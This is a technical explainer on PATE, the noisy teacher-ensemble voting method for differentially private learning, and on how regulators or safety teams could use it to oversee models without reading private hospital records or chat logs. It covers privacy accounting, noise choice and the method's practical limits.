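# Safety oversight of private data through noisy votes of teacher models

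## Overseeing a system without reading the private data

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a method for learning from private records without releasing them. The data holder splits the records into slices and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on how to label a set of public examples, the data holder adds random noise to the vote counts, and a new "student" model learns from the winning labels. The data holder keeps the records and the teachers, and releases only the labels and the student. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, with medical histories and private correspondence in mind. It is also relevant to safety oversight, because the people who must judge whether a system is safe often need to learn from records they have no right to read.

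A regulator might have to check a hospital's patient-risk model, which scores each new patient's chance of getting dangerously worse. The evidence for judging those scores is in the hospital's records of diagnoses, treatments and deaths. The hospital is the data holder, and the regulator is the overseer, which judges the system but sees only what the data holder releases. Under PATE, the hospital would train teachers on slices of its records to predict the real outcomes, then have them vote on patient profiles that are public or invented. It would release the winning labels or a student trained on them. The regulator could then run the risk model on the same profiles and ask the hospital about those where the model and the student disagree. Britain is still developing its rules for such models, and the recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026),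 from the medicines regulator, the MHRA, came out only in September.

Suppose a safety team at a chatbot company wants a detector of harmful chats. The best examples are in users' logs, which the company has promised not to show its staff. The company is the data holder and the safety team is the overseer, even though it is part of the company. The team receives only a detector trained on public chats labeled by the teachers' votes.

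Simpler arrangements leak private data. Data holders have long removed names and addresses before sharing records, but as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, attackers can link the remaining details to outside sources and recover identities. Sharing an ordinary model trained on the records, instead of the records themselves, isn't safe either, because models memorise pieces of their training data. Papernot and colleagues cite an attack that recovered individual faces using only an image classifier's output probabilities.

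### What differential privacy promises

In both leaks, what is released depends too much on one person's record. Differential privacy limits that dependence. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006, and the version in common use today goes as follows.

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record which the other lacks. These are "neighbouring" datasets. Let M be the randomised procedure that the data holder runs, such as counting, voting or training a model, and let S be any set of outputs it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

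$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For any output the data holder might release, the presence of one record changes the probability of releasing it by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The inequality has to hold in both directions, since D and D′ can swap places, and for every hospital record, however unusual. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure, so nobody can tell from a model alone whether it is differentially private.

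Some authors define neighbours by swapping one record for another, a variant that NIST, the US standards agency, lists as *bounded differential privacy*. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the same ε then gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong, so ε values under the two definitions aren't directly comparable.

The number ε limits the privacy loss, and lower is more private. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues call values under one strong and values under ten reasonable. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) restates the guarantee in terms of an attacker who looks at the output and guesses whether a certain person's record was in the data. If the attacker wrongly accuses 5% of the people who were not in the data, and δ is negligible, the paper's inequalities imply that the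 attacker can correctly identify at most 14% of the people who were in it at ε = 1, and at most 37% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the limit is above 99.9%, which is almost no guarantee, so the upper end of the "reasonable" range deserves some suspicion. Real attackers usually do much worse, because these limits allow for an attacker who already knows every other record. A high ε therefore means that the proof can't rule out a leak, but it doesn't show that records leak.

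Even a small allowance δ can permit a serious privacy breach. A hospital that published one complete patient file, picked at random from 100,000, would satisfy the swap version of the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000. Data holders therefore usually set δ below one divided by the number of people in the data.

If one answer has a privacy loss of ε, then k answers have a total loss of at most kε. This property is called composition, and it means that no data holder can answer questions indefinitely. It must set a privacy budget, the total loss it will accept, and stop when the budget runs out. By simple addition, a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 10. A tighter theorem lowers this bound to just under 6 but adds 0.00001 to δ, and PATE uses a still tighter method of accounting. Losses don't add up across separate groups of people. If the regulator puts the same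 questions to twenty hospitals that have no patients in common, each patient's privacy loss comes only from their own hospital's answers.

PATE also needs the post-processing property, which means that a differentially private output stays differentially private however anyone uses it, provided that nobody goes back to the private data. The regulator can therefore copy the released labels, publish them or train any number of models on them without weakening the patients' privacy guarantee.

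### One record, one patient or one user

Differential privacy is defined in terms of one record, but the definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. A patient with ten admissions may fill ten rows of the hospital's table. If neighbouring datasets differ by one row, a guarantee of ε = 1 protects each admission separately. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k, so the patient, whose data spans all ten rows, has the weaker guarantee of ε = 10. Someone trying to learn whether the hospital ever treated the patient for addiction may be able to use evidence from several of those rows.

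Chat logs make this difficulty worse because people repeat themselves. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) distinguishes hiding a single action of a user from hiding the user's whole history, and warns that choosing between such units is hard in practice. NIST calls the weaker kind *event-level privacy*, in which neighbouring datasets differ by one transaction or one row. For text, *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) also mentions sentences, paragraphs and documents as possible units. It gives the example of a banking assistant, where protecting each conversation separately may not stop a model from memorising an account number that the customer typed into many of them. The paper recommends protecting the user, or something larger, wherever possible. An overseer who is told that a release has "ε = 1" should first ask which unit that figure applies to.

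Even a per-user guarantee can be weaker for an individual person. If ε is 1 for each user, someone with two accounts has an effective ε of 2. The guarantee is also weaker for facts that several users mention. If five members of a family each ask the chatbot about one relative's illness, the illness appears in five users' logs and the guarantee for it is about five times weaker, even if the relative has no account.

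Larger units of privacy are possible in principle. A group of hospitals might want to hide each hospital's whole contribution, so that nobody could tell whether a given hospital took part. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the leading methods for generating private text need at least tens of thousands of units, and few projects can recruit that many hospitals. PATE handles larger units more easily because its privacy analysis already assumes that changing a single training example could completely change a teacher's behaviour. The bound therefore depends on how many teachers change, not on how many records change within each one. A hospital that keeps all of a patient's rows in the same teacher's slice can protect the whole patient with the same privacy guarantee as a single row.

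### PATE in outline

For the chatbot company, the whole procedure would run like this:

1. The company splits its logs into, say, 251 slices, with no user in more than one.
2. It trains a teacher on each slice to label a chat "harmful" or "harmless". The logs need labels of their own for this, perhaps from user reports or past moderation decisions.
3. The safety team submits a public chat as a query, and each teacher votes for a label.
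4. The company counts the votes and adds a separate random number to each count.
5. It releases the label with the higher noisy count. The counts themselves stay secret, as do the individual votes.
6. After a fixed number of queries the voting stops, and the student learns from the public chats, some of which now have labels.

Suppose 200 of the 251 teachers vote "harmful". Any one user's logs sit in one slice and can change only one vote, so the label would be the same without that user. This agreement already gives some privacy. But if the vote is 126 to 125, one teacher changing sides would reverse the result, and an attacker who knew everybody else's logs could learn something about the remaining user from the label alone. The noise makes the outcome of such a close vote uncertain with or without that user, and it almost never changes the result of a lopsided vote.

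The company cannot let the safety team query the teachers indefinitely, because each answer uses up part of the privacy budget. It also cannot hand over the teachers themselves, because each was trained on raw logs without privacy protection and may have memorised parts of them. A student model solves both problems. Its privacy loss depends on the number of labels it learned from and does not increase with use. By the post-processing property, the privacy guarantee holds even against someone who studies the student's parameters.

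The main ideas behind PATE predate it. Papernot and colleagues credit Nissim and colleagues (2007), Pathak and colleagues (2010) and especially Hamm and colleagues (2016) with earlier ways of combining models trained on separate data, and Jagannathan and colleagues (2013) with transferring knowledge from private decision trees. Hamm's guarantee held only for a restricted class of simple student models. PATE dropped that restriction, released only the top vote and limited the number of votes. It also let the data holder train teachers by any method. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, the best-known alternative, doesn't allow this because it adds noise at every training step.

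### The query has no such protection

In a follow-up paper, *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) write that the student "only sees public data and privacy-preserving labels". The privacy guarantee covers the records that the teachers trained on, but not the chat or patient profile that someone submits for a label. The teachers process that item in full, and the student then trains on it without noise, so the model that the company gives away could memorise a private chat used as a query. The 2016 paper therefore requires the student's inputs to be public or non-sensitive.

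The rule against using real logs as queries matters because the safety team will be tempted to break it. Public chats may look little like users' real chats, so real logs would probably produce a better detector. But the company would then break its promise to the users whose logs became queries, even though it still kept that promise to the users whose logs trained the teachers.

Protecting the query requires a different kind of tool. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes confidentiality, which stops others from reading a procedure's inputs, from differential privacy, which limits what they can infer from its outputs. *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) combines the two for a group of hospitals. A hospital with a difficult case encrypts the patient's data and sends it to the others, whose models compute on it without revealing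 the data. A go-between adds noise to the combined vote, and only the first hospital learns the winning label. The encryption protects the patient in the query, while the noise protects the patients whose data trained the answering models. Both protections assume that everyone follows the protocol and that the go-between colludes with nobody. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy tools for AI, describes secure hardware as another way to shield an input during processing.

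More noise would not replace encryption, because a useful verdict on a chat has to depend on that chat, and differential privacy limits this dependence. Suppose the verdict had to be differentially private with respect to the chat, with ε = 1, δ = 0 and neighbours defined by swapping the chat for another. If the detector flags 90% of harmful chats, it passes the other 10%. Differential privacy then lets it pass harmless chats at most 2.7 times as often, or 27% of the time, so it would have to flag at least 73% of them.

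PATE therefore suits an overseer who wants to learn a detector, or a benchmark for a risk model, from many people's records. If a regulator instead wants to check whether the risk model sensibly scored one patient who died, an authorized person has to open that patient's record, or the regulator needs an encrypted method like the hospitals'. A PATE student can help with the judgement, but its output on that record is information about the patient that no privacy guarantee covers.

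The safety team may also want to know how many users had a harmful chat last month. The student alone can't provide this number, because it learned from public chats, and the rate of harm in those is a poor guide to the rate among users. The company can get the number by running the student over its own logs internally and releasing only the total, with noise added. One user changes the count by at most one, so at ε = 1 noise with a typical size of one is enough, and it barely changes a count of 4,000. The post-processing guarantee doesn't cover this count, because computing it uses the private logs again. Its privacy loss adds to the loss already incurred in training the student.

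## Splitting the records and training the teachers

PATE first splits the records into disjoint slices, one per teacher, so that each record can influence only one teacher. Changing one record can at most switch that teacher's vote from one label to another, which lowers one vote count by one and raises another by one. The noise has to hide only a change of that size.

Overlapping slices need far more noise. If a record sits in ten slices, ten teachers could all switch from "harmless" to "harmful" because of it. In *Individualized PATE*, Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022) show that, for votes with Gaussian noise, the bound on each vote's privacy loss grows with the square of the number of slices that contain the record. They measure this loss in Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes losses easier to add up over many votes. Putting a record in ten slices instead of one raises the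 bound a hundredfold, and the data holder needs ten times as much noise to bring it back down.

If a hospital randomly assigns each row of its table to one of 250 teachers, a patient with ten admissions will most likely have data with ten different teachers and can change ten votes. Protecting that patient as well as a single row would take ten times the noise. In their 2018 experiments with 250 teachers, Papernot and colleagues used a noise scale of σ = 40 to choose the winning label. At σ = 400, even a unanimous vote between two labels would come out wrong a third of the time. The hospital therefore has to give all of a patient's rows to the same teacher, a rule that *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) includes in its description of PATE.

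How the hospital assigns records to teachers also matters. The privacy proof compares a run of PATE that includes a given patient with a run that doesn't, and Papernot and colleagues assume that only one teacher's records differ between the two runs. A hospital that sorts its patients by surname and cuts the list into 250 equal pieces breaks this assumption, because adding a patient near the top shifts someone across every later boundary. Assigning each patient by a fixed scrambling of their ID number avoids the problem. The teachers also mustn't share anything the hospital computed from the full set of records, such as an average blood pressure used to rescale readings, unless the hospital adds noise to that too.

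### How many teachers

More teachers make the vote easier to protect. If four in five teachers pick the right one of two labels, ten teachers produce a gap of 6 votes and 250 teachers a gap of 150. One record moves one vote in either case, so the same noise hides its effect. At a noise scale of 20, the setting in the 2016 PATE experiments, the wrong label would win 43% of the time with ten teachers and about 0.13% of the time with 250.

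Splitting the records among 250 teachers makes each one less accurate, because it learns from only 1/250 of the data. Papernot and colleagues tested this in 2016 on two collections of digit images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). Their 250 teachers averaged 83.86% accuracy on MNIST and 83.18% on SVHN, while a single model trained on all the data reached 99.18% and 92.8%. Voting recovered much of the lost accuracy because the teachers didn't all make the same mistakes. The label that won the noisy vote was right 93.18% of the time on MNIST and 87.79% on SVHN. On average, the top label led the runner-up by more than 150 votes, or 60% of the teachers. Both tasks were easy even in 2016, and the results are now mostly of historical interest.

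The 2018 follow-up used Glyph, a harder and much larger collection of 65 million images of 150 printed symbols, with at least a tenth of the images mislabelled. Papernot and colleagues trained ensembles of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 teachers, so each teacher had 650,000 images in the smallest ensemble and 13,000 in the largest. Larger ensembles gave better accuracy for the same privacy loss, as long as each teacher had enough data.

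Few overseers will find a data holder with 65 million labelled records. A hospital with 50,000 patients could give each of 250 teachers the records of only 200. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Private-kNN*, point out that splitting CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, among 250 teachers also leaves each with only 200 examples, and that accuracy then falls below 50%. A model trained on all the photographs without privacy protection reached 80.5%. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, cites a comparison in which PATE-based generators of artificial data often beat differentially private gradient descent, but that comparison used data that split well, which medical data often won't.

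An overseer can relieve the shortage a little by asking a question with fewer possible answers. Papernot and colleagues expect tasks with many possible labels to need more teachers, so "harmful or harmless" should need fewer than a choice among forty kinds of harm. Changing the question doesn't help when a harm is so rare that most slices contain no example of it.

### Teachers that need less data

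A language model has already learned a great deal before it sees any private records, so it needs very few of them. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) put one labelled private example into each of 200 prompts for GPT-3 and treated each prompted model as a teacher. The teachers voted on labels for up to 500 public texts, and the student was a prompt containing the newly labelled public text that worked best. This method, PromptPATE, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 88.8% accuracy at ε = 0.178. GPT-3 scored 76.3% with no example and 93.8% with the best private example. PromptPATE also raised accuracy at sorting encyclopedia entries by topic from 44.2% to 80.3%, at ε = 0.194.

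With prompted teachers, a few hundred users' chats might be enough for the chatbot company's safety team to build a detector. But agreement between prompted teachers is weaker evidence than agreement between ordinary ones. When 200 ordinary teachers agree, 200 separate groups of records support the same answer. Prompted teachers may agree because they are all the same underlying model, a possibility that Duan and colleagues raise. The team should run the same queries on the model without any private examples, and attribute only the difference in results to the users' logs.

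The company also has to consider who runs the model. *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system in which several commercial language models assess students' test answers, with noise added to protect each model's prediction. It warns that the providers can still log and process the raw answers. A company can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

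Hospital records are more often tables than text. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) gives disjoint sets of rows to TabPFN, a ready-made model that predicts a missing column from example rows. It generates the queries from the possible range of each column, so it needs no public records. On five small datasets of 748 to 5,404 records, balanced accuracy (the average over the classes, so that guessing scores 50%) was 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1, compared with 76.7% without privacy. The privacy guarantee is very weak at ε = 10, and the labels are barely better than guesses at ε = 1. Larger datasets help in some cases. The loss at ε = 10 nearly vanished on census records of 48,842 people, but was still about 12 points on 38,474 records of electricity prices.

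Invented queries can work poorly when one outcome is much rarer than the other. On one such dataset, queries spread over the whole range of each column gave 62% balanced accuracy at ε = 10. Wahdany and colleagues raised this to 88% by using part of the privacy budget to compute noisy averages of the real data, then inventing queries near those averages. A regulator that wants to test a risk model on invented patients would probably need to use part of the privacy budget to make them realistic.

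If the regulator wants numerical risk scores instead of labels, the teachers' predictions can be averaged, with noise added. With K teachers, one record can shift the average by at most 1/K of the scale. The results so far are poor. In tests at ε = 10, the typical error was 76% to 81% of the spread of the true values, compared with 100% for always predicting the average.

Text is harder still, because each word or word fragment is a new vote. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) compares its method with PMixED, an earlier method that protects the records by moving each model's output closer to that of a public model. The more text PMixED has to produce on a fixed privacy budget, the closer it moves the outputs. Across a million fragments, PMixED kept 1% to 3% of the benefit of training on the private text, while the new method kept 98%.

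The new method uses 128 overlapping slices instead of disjoint ones, with each record in exactly 64, so under PATE's analysis one record could sway 64 votes. Its guarantee, PAC privacy, limits how much the output helps an attacker infer which of the 128 slices is in use. The noise then depends on how much the models actually disagree, rather than on the worst that one record could do. An overseer shouldn't read this guarantee as a differential privacy ε. The experiment used GPT-2-small, a model from 2019, and Wikipedia articles, so nobody yet knows whether the method would produce a usable summary of something like how users ask a chatbot about weapons.

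### Single records as teachers, and unequal votes

Private-kNN draws a random sample of the private records for each query instead of splitting them into slices. It finds the k sampled records most similar to the query, and each votes with its own label. Adding or removing one record changes at most one of these neighbours. Sampling also reduces the privacy loss, because any given record usually isn't in the sample. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues reached 70.8% accuracy with this method at ε = 2.92.

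Private-kNN protects individual records, and it has no slices to keep one user's records together. A user who wrote forty similar chats could therefore supply many of the nearest neighbours to a query, each with its own vote. The company would have to limit each user to one vote before it could promise to protect each user's privacy.

A successor, Ind-KNN, gives every record its own privacy budget and lets it vote until that budget runs out. According to *Private Prediction Strikes Back!* (2023), common queries use little privacy budget because many records resemble them. By the same logic, repeated queries about something unusual, which is often what a safety team is looking for, would use up the budgets of the few relevant records.

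Ordinary PATE has one privacy budget for everybody, so the most cautious person in the data determines when the voting stops. Mühl and colleagues let people have different budgets. A data holder can copy the records of less worried people into several slices, accepting greater privacy loss for them, or it can keep the slices disjoint, group people with the same preference under the same teachers, and give some teachers' votes more weight than others. In one MNIST test, 34% of the records had a budget of ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. Both methods produced more than 1,300 labels, compared with 365 from ordinary PATE, with almost the same accuracy.

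The overseer gets over three times as many answers, but they lean toward the people who mind least about privacy. If patients with addictions tend to choose the strictest setting, a benchmark built from these labels will reflect them least. Consent is another worry. Mühl and colleagues warn against nudging people into giving up protection, and suggest that each person choose "high", "average" or "low" while a regulator or ethics committee decides which ε each word stands for. If the regulator is also the overseer, it would be setting the privacy of the patients whose data it wants more answers from.

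### Hospitals as teachers

Some data is already split, as when hospitals aren't allowed to pool their records. Each hospital can train one teacher, and the privacy proof still holds because it doesn't require the data to be split at random. CaPC, the encrypted voting system from Choquette-Choo and colleagues, works this way, and a regulator could take the place of the hospital that queries the others. Each hospital casts one vote, so the noise can hide the hospital's entire contribution. But a patient treated at three hospitals can affect three votes.

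The larger problem is the small number of hospitals. Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran their SVHN test at ε = 2 with 250 participants and about 550 queries each. On CIFAR-10, with 50 participants, they set ε at 20, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. They suggest that each institution split its own records among several teachers. This still protects a patient whose records all go to one teacher, but a hospital with ten teachers has ten votes, so hiding its whole contribution is much harder. Encryption also makes each prediction 100 to 1,000 times slower.

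Hospitals also differ in ways that random slices don't. Each random slice resembles the whole dataset, so when teachers disagree, the likely reason is too little data or a hard case. If each teacher is instead trained on one hospital's records, 12 of 20 might label a patient profile "high risk" while 8 label it "low risk". Those eight may be wrong, but their hospitals may also treat such patients better, so that fewer die, or record complications differently. The vote makes the majority's label the benchmark, so a regulator that tests the risk model at one of the eight hospitals could mistake good local care for an error in the model. The chatbot company can avoid this problem by assigning users to slices at random rather than by country or language.

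In CaPC's tests on uneven data, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed 80% of the horses, ships and trucks from the CIFAR-10 training data, and found that labels from the vote raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.94 points. This is good evidence that voting helps when participants have gaps in their training data. But the participants all agreed on what a horse is, so the tests don't show whether voting helps hospitals that may define "high risk" differently.

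A regulator that needs to see where hospitals differ could have each one run PATE separately and compare the released labels, provided each hospital has enough patients to split among its own teachers. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), each institution instead fine-tunes its own language model with differentially private training, and all the models answer the same public prompts. The regulator could compare the answers directly because they are already differentially private. The privacy loss comes from the training and grows with each additional round.

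## Adding noise to the vote and counting its privacy cost

The data holder has to choose how much noise to add to the teachers' vote counts. More noise makes the wrong label win more often, but each answer then reveals less about any one record.

The 2016 version of PATE uses noise from a Laplace distribution. If $n_j$ teachers choose label $j$, Papernot and colleagues release the label with the highest noisy count:

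$$\arg\max_j \left\{ n_j + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \right\}$$

A Laplace random number is most likely to fall near zero, and its probability density drops by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 1/γ votes away from zero. The noise scale is therefore 1/γ, so a larger γ means less noise and weaker privacy. One sentence in the 2016 paper states the reverse, but the paper's privacy analysis is correct on this point.

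The 2018 version replaces Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve with standard deviation σ:

$$\arg\max_j \left\{ n_j + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) \right\}$$

Gaussian noise produces very large values less often than Laplace noise does. This matters most when there are many labels, because each label's count gets its own random number, and one large value can be enough to make the wrong label win. With the 150 symbols of the Glyph dataset, the chance that noise raises at least one count by more than three standard deviations is about 18% with Gaussian noise and 66% with Laplace noise.

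### How often the wrong label wins

A rival label wins if its random number exceeds the leader's by more than the gap between their vote counts. The difference between two independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, with variance 2σ², so the probability of this is easy to write down. Adding it up over all the rivals gives the bound that Papernot and colleagues use:

$$\Pr[\text{wrong winner}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne i^*} \mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

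Here $i^*$ is the label with the most votes, and erfc, the complementary error function, measures how much of a bell curve lies in its tails. "Wrong" means only that the noise changed the winning label. The formula doesn't cover mistakes in the teachers' own choice.

With two labels, the bound is the exact probability. Suppose the chatbot company has 250 teachers and sets σ = 40. If they vote 230 to 20 that a chat is harmful, the noise reverses the result about 0.01% of the time. This rises to about 2.6% for a vote of 180 to 70 and about 19% for 150 to 100. A student trained on many chats with 150 to 100 votes would get the wrong label for almost one in five of them, even if the majority of teachers is always right.

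With more than two labels, the chance that noise changes the winner also depends on how the dissenting votes are spread. Suppose 160 of the 250 teachers vote for one of ten labels. If the other 90 all vote for the same rival, that rival wins about 11% of the time. If they split evenly over the nine rivals, the chance that any rival wins is at most 3.6%. A hospital whose teachers split between two similar diagnoses will therefore get noisier labels than one whose teachers make scattered mistakes.

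### Counting the cost without looking at the votes

The simplest way to count the privacy cost is to assume the worst case for every vote, in which one record changes a teacher's vote and so moves two counts by one each. Under Laplace noise, each of these moves changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^γ, so ε is at most 2γ per answer. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used a noise scale of 20, so γ was 0.05 and the bound was 0.1 per answer. This matches their theorem, but their experimental section gives 0.05.

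Instead of simply adding up these costs, the 2016 paper applies the tighter composition theorem, which limits the total for k answers to

$$\varepsilon = 4k\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)}$$

which is 5.80 for 100 answers at δ = 0.00001. For 1,000 answers at δ = 0.000001 it is between 26 and 27, which is no protection at all.

Gaussian noise needs a different method, because no finite ε covers it with δ = 0. A bell curve's tails are so thin that, far enough out, moving the curve by a single vote changes the probability by an enormous factor. Such outcomes are extremely unlikely, so it makes sense to look at an average over outcomes instead of the worst one. Rényi differential privacy does this. Let P(x) be the probability of output x when a given record is in the data, and Q(x) the probability when it isn't. The Rényi divergence of order λ is

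$$D_\lambda(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda - 1} \ln \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\lambda}\right]$$

and a procedure has a Rényi cost of r at order λ if this divergence is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The order can be any number above 1. A higher λ gives more weight to outputs whose probability changes a lot, and as λ goes to infinity only the largest change counts, which brings back ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0.

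Moving one count by one vote has a Rényi cost of λ/2σ² under Gaussian noise. A teacher that changes sides moves two counts, so each answer costs λ/σ². These costs simply add up over answers, even if the overseer chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. At the end, the data holder converts the total back into an ordinary ε by adding ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1). For k answers this gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{k\lambda}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda - 1}$$

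The formula holds for every λ above 1, so the data holder can use whichever λ gives the lowest ε. With σ = 40 and δ = 0.00001, the best λ for 100 answers is about 14.6, where the two terms are 0.91 and 0.85, giving an ε of 1.76. For 1,000 answers, the best λ is about 5.3, and ε is 5.99.

Under the same formula, a single answer has an ε of 0.17, so adding up a hundred separate ε values would give 17 instead of 1.76. Most of this reduction comes from converting to ε only once. The total also grows more slowly than the number of answers, so ten times as many answers give an ε 3.4 times as large.

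Suppose an attacker starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a certain user's logs were in the data. The guarantee caps this chance at about 85% after 100 answers and 99.8% after 1,000. If the company requires ε = 1, it can release only 33 answers at σ = 40. Releasing 1,000 answers at the same ε would require σ of about 219, and with that much noise even a vote of 230 to 20 would come out wrong a quarter of the time.

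More precise privacy accounting lowers ε a little. The Rényi method is convenient, but its conversion step loses some precision. Accountants that track the full distribution of the privacy loss give tighter results. For Gaussian noise, the exact calculation lowers ε from 1.76 to about 1.36 for 100 answers, and from 5.99 to about 5.0 for 1,000. The teachers and the noise stay the same, and only the proof improves. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* reports a similar gain for differentially private gradient descent. At ε = 1, a tighter accountant raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.3% to 63.5% because the same ε then allowed less noise, but at ε = 3 the gain disappeared. An overseer comparing the ε values of two data holders should therefore ask how each one calculated them.

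### Is Gaussian noise the best choice?

For a single answer, Laplace noise gives a smaller privacy loss. At a scale of 20, its ε is 0.1 with δ = 0, while Gaussian noise with σ = 14.1 has an ε of nearly 0.5. But these two settings have the same Rényi bound at low orders, so after 100 answers, Rényi accounting puts both totals at about 5.3. The Gaussian noise has half the standard deviation, and it overturns a vote of 150 to 100 only 0.6% of the time, compared with 9% for the Laplace noise. PATE needs hundreds or thousands of labels, so it benefits from switching from Laplace to Gaussian noise. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's survey also attributes this benefit to the tighter bounds that Rényi accounting yields for Gaussian noise over many queries.

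In 2018 Papernot and colleagues tested this on Glyph with 1,000 teachers and 4,000 queries. Gaussian noise had the lower privacy cost at every level of label accuracy, but their explanation overstates the effect. They write that with a gap of 4σ the Gaussian version picks the wrong label with a probability of about one in ten million, whereas their own error formula gives 0.23%. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation would give 0.67%, about three times as high.

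*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* compares a family of noise distributions with one adjustable exponent to see whether another shape would be better than both. An exponent of 1 gives Laplace noise, 2 gives Gaussian noise, and higher values give a flatter middle and even thinner tails. The paper reuses the original votes of the 250 MNIST and SVHN teachers and compares shapes at equal privacy. Label accuracy was about the same for every exponent from 1 to 2.5 and slightly lower for higher exponents. In simulated votes where the majority was right, exponents close to 2 were nearly optimal.

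The test on the real votes is weaker evidence than it looks. The noise typically moved a count by fewer than ten votes, while the average gap between the top two labels was more than 150, so noise of any shape was unlikely to change the winning label. Noise that small also allows a large privacy loss. At σ = 10, a hundred answers would give ε = 7.8 by the Rényi formula. The simulations and the Glyph comparison are better reasons to use Gaussian noise, and nothing so far suggests that a data holder would gain much by looking for a better shape.

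### A near-certain winner costs less

The fixed privacy loss of λ/σ² is the same for a landslide as for a tie, although a landslide reveals much less. In a vote of 126 to 124 with σ = 40, the leading label wins 51.4% of the time. If one teacher changed sides, the vote would be tied and each label would win half the time. Either result therefore changes an attacker's odds about that teacher's data by roughly 3%.

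In a vote of 230 to 20, the leading label wins 99.990% of the time, or 99.988% if one teacher changes sides, so the probability of this result shifts by less than 0.002%. The other label wins about once in ten thousand votes. The same change of sides shifts that probability by about 15%, but the result is too rare for this to matter much on average.

Papernot and colleagues formalize this as a reduction in the privacy loss counted for a vote. The data holder uses the error formula to calculate q, an upper bound on the probability that the leading label loses. A theorem converts q into a bound on Rényi privacy loss that approaches zero as q does. For a close vote, this bound can be larger than the fixed one, so the data holder computes both and uses the smaller. The table shows the results of their 2018 formulas for 100 answers with 250 teachers, two labels, σ = 40 and δ = 0.00001, assuming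 every vote has the same split.

| Votes | Wrong label wins | ε by the fixed charge | ε after looking at the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230–20 | 0.01% | 1.76 | 0.39 |
| 180–70 | 2.6% | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| 150–100 | 19% | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The reduction in privacy loss is large only for lopsided votes, and it matters more as the number of answers grows. A thousand answers, each decided by a vote of 230 to 20, would have a total privacy loss of about 0.66 instead of 5.99.

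In the 2016 experiments, this kind of counting lowered ε from 5.80 to 2.04 for 100 MNIST labels, and from over 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 SVHN labels. The MNIST figure could probably have been lower, because Papernot and colleagues tried only eight orders. With so few, the conversion to ε adds at least 1.44 at δ = 0.00001, even if the votes themselves add no privacy loss. In one of the 2018 Glyph runs, where queries on which the teachers disagreed also went unanswered, ε was 0.84, compared with 10.14 under a standard composition theorem.

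A query's privacy cost falls when the teachers largely agree, but these are the queries an overseer needs least. If 230 of 250 teachers call a chat harmful, the safety team could probably have recognised it without them. Borderline chats, and new kinds of abuse that appear in only some teachers' slices of the data, split the teachers and get little or no reduction. A safety team that picks its queries for their difficulty should therefore budget for the fixed privacy cost per query.

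Planning is also harder, because nobody knows the privacy cost of an answer until the teachers have voted. In TabPATE, Wahdany and colleagues keep a running total and stop labelling when the privacy budget is used up, so the overseer can't be sure in advance how many labels it will get.

### The privacy cost is itself private

If the privacy loss is calculated from the votes, it depends on the records behind them, and publishing it can leak information about those records. Suppose a hospital announces a privacy loss of ε = 1.683 for its labels. An attacker who knows every record but one could repeat the calculation with and without the missing patient and see which version gives 1.683. Stopping when the running total reaches the privacy budget can also leak information, because the number of answers then depends on the private votes. The fixed bound avoids both leaks, because anyone can compute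 it from σ, δ and the number of answers.

Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the data-dependent ε "should not be revealed", but they published it without noise. This harmed nobody because the images came from public benchmarks, but a hospital couldn't do the same. They estimated that publishing ε safely would have required noise of less than 0.5 for MNIST and less than 1.0 for SVHN.

If the hospital added ordinary noise to its ε before publishing it, the noise would have to cover the largest change that one record could cause in any possible dataset. This change is large because one record can alter a teacher's vote on every query. The change might be tiny for the hospital's real votes, since most of them are lopsided. But fitting the noise to this smaller change, called the local sensitivity, could itself leak information, because the local sensitivity also depends on private data.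 If it jumped when one patient joined the dataset, the size of the noise would reveal that the patient had joined.

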